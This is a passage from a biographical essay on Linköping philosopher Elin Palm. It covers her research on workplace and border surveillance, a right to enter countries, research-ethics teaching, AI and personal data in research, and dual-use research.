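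Palm, Collste, Nordgren and Marcel Verweij, an ethicist whose academic profile lists Utrecht University, set out the method in a chapter of guidelines in *Interdisciplinary Assessment of Personal Health Monitoring*, the project's 2013 book. They combined ethical theory with interviews and tried this approach in small pilot studies of three products: Careousel, a device for managing medicines; Giraff, a robot on wheels with a screen for video calls; and I-Care, home-help software that combines an alarm with a register. They concluded that the interviews gave a richer understanding than theory alone. Like Palm and Hansson, they wanted products to be assessed before they reach the market.

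### The I-Care study

I-Care was already in use when Palm assessed it in her 2013 article on home help. She interviewed a small number of Swedish home helpers about how they had experienced the software and reacted to its arrival. She then used the interviews to analyse its effect on privacy, autonomy and equality. Ethnologists and organisational researchers had studied surveillance in home help before, but by her account nobody had done so from an ethical perspective.

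Palm calls software like this surveillance-capable technology, meaning that employers can use it to monitor people even if they introduced it for another purpose. For example, a register that proves a client received her evening visit could also show a manager how long the home helper stayed.

Palm found that home helpers' acceptance of the monitoring depended on whether they were aware of it, had enough relevant information about it, and had a chance to influence how the employer carried it out. She used the study to suggest conditions for ethically acceptable surveillance at work.

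Employees' acceptance of surveillance is not enough to show that it is acceptable, because a well-informed home helper who no longer objects may have given up. Influence is the most convincing of the conditions, because employees who can change the rules have less need to adapt to them. The study was also too small to show how common any reaction was among home helpers.

### A right to enter but not to settle

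Migrants at a border have far less influence over their surveillance than home helpers do. Palm's research group, "The Ethics of Migration", asks when, if ever, a state may restrict movement across its borders, and whether it may use surveillance to control migration. Linköping University also lists questions about the rights of irregular migrants, who lack permission to be in a country, and about how to understand and protect the right to seek asylum. Palm worked on these subjects with Yusuf Yuksekdag. In 2018 the Nordic applied ethics journal *Etikk i praksis* published their opening article for a special issue on whom states include and exclude.

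Palm began *Rights that trump* (2013) with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 13 gives everyone the right to move freely within a state, to leave any country and to return to their own. Article 14 gives them the right to seek asylum from persecution. But the declaration contains no general right to enter a foreign country, so people who have the right to leave their country may have no other country they can enter.

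Palm wants to close this gap. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human rights protect normative agency, a person's capacity to choose a life of her own and pursue it. The philosopher James Griffin had built a general theory of human rights on this idea.
2. People need to be able to move, including across borders, to exercise that capacity.
3. Rights that protect normative agency trump the ordinary interests of states, such as an interest in keeping people out.
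4. A right to leave achieves little if no other country has to let the person in.
5. The right to mobility should therefore be symmetric and cover both leaving and entering.

It does not include a right to immigrate and settle. Palm thought a right to enter would also strengthen the right to asylum, since people generally have to reach a country before they can apply there. A state can therefore avoid having to refuse applications by stopping people on the way. In her view, the EU's surveillance-based controls obstruct the rights in both articles.

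Palm argues that a state's interest in restricting access to its territory does not outweigh a person's right to seek asylum. This is her answer to defenders of state sovereignty, who will object that citizens maintain their country's institutions together and may therefore decide whom to let in. Her claim is also narrower than it first seems, because it leaves out settlement, and citizens could still decide who joins them permanently.

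Her answer is convincing for refugees but weaker for other travellers, because someone whom France refuses a weekend in Paris can still choose and pursue a life of her own. Another objection is that where people live shapes their lives much more than where they can visit, so if normative agency supports a right to enter, it seems to support a right to settle even more. Palm could reply that people need a decent range of places to live, not access to all of them, but then most people could also do without a right to enter every country.

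### Passports and Libya

Much of Palm's work on border technology does not depend on this argument. She points out that even people who think states may restrict immigration can want to limit the harm surveillance does, for instance to privacy. In her thesis, she had similarly argued that employers should look for the least intrusive system. In her 2016 article *Conflicting Interests in the Development of a Harmonized EU e-Passport*, she discussed the ethics of a common European passport containing biometric data, such as fingerprints. Such a passport may help travellers cross a border quickly, but they cannot replace their fingerprints if somebody steals the data.

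Since 12 October 2025, the EU's Entry/Exit System has registered the fingerprints and photographs of non-EU citizens who come for short stays. Linköping University (2025) reports that the EU is also connecting its migration databases. Palm's proposal might require something similar, since a state that must admit people but need not let them stay will want to know who has left.

In 2020 Palm published *Externalized Migration Governance and the Limits of Sovereignty*, on the EU's partnership agreements with Libya. A state externalizes migration control by having another country stop migrants before they reach the state's own border. This is difficult to defend by appealing to sovereignty, which may entitle Italy to decide who enters Italy but does not obviously entitle Italy or the EU to have people stopped in Libya. Such agreements can also interfere with the right to leave a country, which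 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already recognises, so someone who rejects the right to enter that Palm proposed in 2013 would still have a reason to object to them.

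## Research ethics, AI and dual use, 2020 to 2026

After 2020 Palm turned from the ethics of monitoring people to the ethics of research. Her Swedish page at Linköping University lists five works from 2024 and 2025, all on research ethics, AI or ethical expertise. The English version still describes her migration work and lists nothing later than the article on Libya. Her title is senior associate professor (*biträdande professor*), a rank below full professor.

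Research ethics is close to Palm's earlier subject because researchers also collect information about people who may not be in a good position to refuse. One question at Linköping University's Centre for Applied Ethics is how to balance the knowledge scientists gain from registers against the right to privacy.

### A course for doctoral students

Palm's division teaches doctoral students in medicine, technology, and the arts and sciences, according to Linköping University's *Division of Philosophy and Applied Ethics (FTE)*. In spring 2024 she was responsible for the introductory course in research ethics at the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. She gave five of the seven lectures and led all three seminars, according to the schedule, Linköping University's *Introduction to Research Ethics* (2024). Johanna Nählinder taught publication ethics, and Elisabet Permvall taught the EU's General Data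 Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The first lectures covered the goals of research and researchers' responsibility. Students then learned the Swedish rules on ethical review. Researchers may need approval before they study people, human tissue, sensitive personal data or data on criminal offences, according to the Swedish National Data Service's *Ethical review*. On the morning of 18 March, Palm spent an hour on the law and how to fill in an application. For the two-hour seminar that followed, students had read two critical texts on ethics review, Allen's *Getting Beyond Form Filling* and Rivière's *Looking from the Outside/In*.

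Another seminar covered consent, and a lecture covered misconduct. The readings for that lecture included an article by Lee, who thinks competition for research grants has made fraud worse. At the last meeting, students presented short papers and discussed each other's work. The reading list treats research ethics as more than getting an application approved, though a reading list is poor evidence of what a teacher believes.

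### What ethical review leaves out

Palm also edited *Research ethics: ethical review and beyond* (2024) with Lars Lindblom, who had led the 2003 study of inspections. Lindblom is also a senior associate professor at Linköping and executive editor of the journal *De Ethica*. According to Linköping University's *Lars Lindblom*, his interests include theories of justice, labour unions and assumptions about agency in AI. In 2025 he published an article on consent and employer authority, a subject close to that of Palm's thesis.

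Swedish ethical review exists to protect the people whom researchers study. A project can do that and still be objectionable because it harms other people. For example, a team might get proper consent from every volunteer for a study of how people walk, then leave a junior colleague's name off the article and sell the method to a government that wants to recognise masked protesters.

Some scholars doubt that ethical review should cover as much research as it does. In *Should social science and the humanities have to undergo ethical review?*, a chapter of the anthology, Bülow, Johansson and colleagues (2024) assess four common arguments on the question. Some Swedish researchers in these fields would rather govern themselves, while others want outsiders to decide, to ensure impartiality. Some also report that researchers sometimes deliberately choose topics or methods that need no approval,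 which is a loss if the topics they avoid are important. But a sociologist who interviews former gang members can put them in danger without touching them, so the lack of a medical procedure is a weak reason for an exemption.

Palm's own position on how far review should extend is unconfirmed. The chapter is not evidence of her view, because an editor need not agree with her contributors. She wrote the introduction with Lindblom, and it is only four pages long.

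In March 2026 the Swedish government proposed amendments to the Ethical Review Act in Regeringskansliet's *En mer ändamålsenlig reglering av etikprövning av forskning som avser människor* (2026). They take effect on 1 July 2027 and include new exemptions. The government has told the Ethical Review Authority to write guidance on these exemptions, according to Regeringskansliet's *Etikprövningsmyndigheten ska ta fram vägledning om nya undantag i etikprövningslagen* (2026). As the law exempts more research, researchers will have to rely more on what they have learned about ethics elsewhere, including in courses like Palm's.

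### Ethics committees and their expertise

Many governments have a national ethics committee to advise them on questions much larger than a single research project, such as how to regulate gene technology. Palm wrote about these committees in a 2024 chapter, "Ethical expertise - in force of what and in whose service?", for a series from her division. Martin Berzell edited the volume, according to PhilPeople's *Division of Philosophy, History, Arts and Religion (FHKR)*.

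Her title raises the questions of what entitles a committee to speak as an expert on ethics and whom the committee serves. Palm's answers are unconfirmed, but both questions have come up before in the wider debate.

A geneticist on such a committee knows things about genes that a minister does not, but it is less clear what the philosopher knows. She can show that an argument for banning one treatment would also justify banning another that everybody accepts, and she is less likely than most people to overlook a relevant consideration. This makes her an expert on arguments, but not obviously on what to do, since equally well-trained philosophers reach opposite conclusions about embryo research. A committee could instead base its authority on having doctors, lawyers, patients and politicians as members, but then it claims to represent people, and a parliament has a better claim to that.

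A government that appoints an expert committee may want advice or a respectable reason to postpone a decision. The Lund University paper *Why are expert committee deliberations in need of democratic control?* argues that expert committees, and ethics committees in particular, need democratic control, with special attention to the Swedish National Council of Bioethics. But a committee under close political control is not much use as an independent adviser. Publishing its reasons and its members' disagreements would help, because citizens could then judge the arguments without having to trust the committee.

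The authority a committee needs also depends on its task. In ethical technology assessment, Palm and Hansson had the ethicist identify problems and left others to resolve them. A committee that did only this could justify its position much more easily than one that told a government what was right.

### AI and data about people

LiU E-Press, the university's open-access publisher, published the second anthology, *AI and Challenges to Personal Data and Data Protection in Research*, on 30 May 2025. Palm and Lindblom edited it, and this time Palm wrote the introduction alone. The content of her introduction is unconfirmed.

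Suppose a research group has recorded interviews with 200 home-care clients about loneliness. The clients agreed to take part in that study. Two years later, the group wants to use the recordings to train a model that detects depression from speech.

The first difficulty is consent, which under Swedish law must be specific to particular research. The clients agreed to talk about loneliness before anyone had planned a depression detector, so nobody could have told them about it. Even if the researchers ask again, some clients will have died or moved. Others may agree but change their minds after the model has learned from their voices. The researchers can easily delete a recording, but removing its influence from the model may mean training the model again without it.

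Data protection law also requires anyone who collects personal data to state a specific purpose, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with it. Mid Sweden University's *The General Data Protection Regulation from a research perspective* explains that an exception allows researchers to use data from one project in later ones. This exception may cover training the model, although the new project would need its own ethical review because it concerns people's health. If the group releases the model and an employer uses it to screen job applicants, the exception is much less likely to apply, because the interviews would then serve a purpose unrelated to research.

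The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, but removing names from the recordings is not enough to make them anonymous. According to *Processing of personal data for researchers*, guidance from the Swedish data protection authority (IMY), information that cannot identify anyone by itself may do so in combination with other data. For example, a client who mentions her village, her years as a midwife and her twin sons is almost as identifiable as if she had given her name. IMY warns that anonymising data can be very difficult, and AI makes it harder because it makes such combinations easier to search for.

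The legal definition of personal data is also not fully settled. *Evolution of Personal Data in the Court of Justice's Case Law*, by Lundström and Slokenberga, traces how the EU's highest court has interpreted each part of the definition, including what makes a person "identifiable", and what those interpretations mean for research. A university that keeps the key to a coded data set can identify the participants, but a partner who receives only the coded data may not be able to. Whether the partner holds personal data depends on whether it could realistically find out who the participants are.

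A model can also produce personal data that nobody collected. *Generative AI and Data Protection* (2025) states that training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, inevitably relies on personal data and may even create it. In the invented case, the model might conclude that a client is depressed although she never said so and no doctor has diagnosed her. She consented to share what she said, and it is hard to see how that consent could cover a diagnosis she did not know about.

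Palm had already made two of these points at KTH, about the purpose of collecting data and the danger of combining individually harmless facts. Her idea of contextualized consent also fits the case, since a client may consent because she depends on the people asking. The points about trained models and inferred diagnoses come from data protection and its scholars, and crediting them to Palm would require further evidence.

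Her known work on AI is about research and personal data. She is not known to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

### The meaning of dual use

The third anthology that Palm edited with Lindblom, *Dual Use and Good Research Practice* (2026), deals with research that people can use for harm. Palm organised a workshop on the same subject at Linköping that drew about 60 people, so the book may have grown out of it.

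Under EU export law, a dual-use product is one that has a civilian use but could also be used for military purposes or to build weapons of mass destruction. This includes software, design drawings and advice as well as objects, so a researcher may need a licence to publish an article. In *Great responsibility falls on researchers*, Fredrik Karlsson, who advises researchers at KTH, told the Swedish university teachers' magazine Universitetsläraren that he knew of no case in which anyone had obtained such a licence; researchers make their results vaguer instead.

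The subject became urgent because the EU was asking whether to open its Horizon programme, which had funded only civil research for 30 years, to possible military applications. Universitetsläraren's *Blurred barriers between civil and military research* reports that most of the universities and academic organisations that replied, including KTH and the Swedish Research Council, opposed the change. They feared that security rules would damage openness and international collaboration. By 2026 the idea had become less controversial. In March, officials from the European Commission presented a "dual-use by design" approach for the next programme to a meeting of YERUN (2026), a network of European universities. Lindblom's chapter in the anthology is called "Dual Use by Design: Questions and Concerns".

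Palm uses "dual use" more broadly than the export rules do. She told Universitetsläraren that she starts from its meaning in technology and science studies, where the challenge is to keep knowledge of great benefit to society from being used for harmful purposes of any kind. Under this definition, a facial recognition program raises a dual-use question if a landlord can use it to track his tenants, even if no army wants it. According to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, members of a large European brain research project made the same choice, preferring to speak of beneficial and harmful uses. The broader meaning seems better for ethics, since a civilian police force can also oppress people, but it would not work as a rule for export licences, because almost anything can serve a harmful purpose.

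### Looking for harm before the launch

Palm concedes that "we cannot see into the future", but she wants researchers to identify undesirable effects before a new technology is on the market and it is too late. She and Hansson made the same demand for early assessment in 2006. It faces the objection Brey raised in 2012, that many harmful uses are hard to foresee.

Her two statements are compatible, because engineers can look for harmful uses without predicting which of them will happen. For example, engineers who build a drone to find lost hikers by their body heat can see that it could also find refugees in a forest. They can ask who would want to use it that way, and whether they could limit what the drone records or who may buy it.

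They cannot easily foresee who will control the technology in twenty years, and they cannot find out by studying the drone. Helping to strengthen Sweden's defence may seem right today, but in the magazine's hypothetical examples, Russia uses the result against Ukraine, or a future autocratic Swedish government uses it against its own people.

Dual use also makes assessment harder to time than it was in 2006. The continuous assessment that Palm and Hansson proposed relies on later correction, such as a company changing a product in its next version. A scientist cannot withdraw a method from everyone who has read about it, so any assessment of this kind of knowledge has to come before publication.

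Palm has noticed a change in how her doctoral students react to the Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists, which has shaped discussion of researchers' individual responsibility since 1984, when the nuclear arms race was under way. She says the code requires researchers to work for freedom and peace. Many students now find this difficult to apply because they see threats that they think research must take into account. They are also unsure how far they are responsible for technology when the world is so unstable. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a student may well think that work on air defence protects freedom, while a stricter reader of the code would say that weapons research cannot serve peace. Palm reports the students' difficulty but does not say that the code is wrong.

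She also doubts that individuals can carry this responsibility alone. She told the magazine that it can be "extremely difficult" for a single doctoral student or researcher to stand up for their conscience, and that it can be hard to know enough about what is going on in a large collaborative project. A student who writes the image-recognition part of a program may never learn what a partner in another country does with it. A student who does find out may need her supervisor's support to finish her degree, which puts her in much the same position as the job applicants in Palm's thesis.

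Universities often have staff who help with export controls, but they can only say whether a project is legal. According to the magazine, ethical reflection on the merging of civil and military research needs other forums. Palm's workshop was one such forum, and in a forum like this a worried student can find out that others share her doubts. It may also bring together people who know different parts of the same project. It would help the student more if participants could also question the project's leaders as a group and expect an answer, because otherwise she still has to confront them alone.
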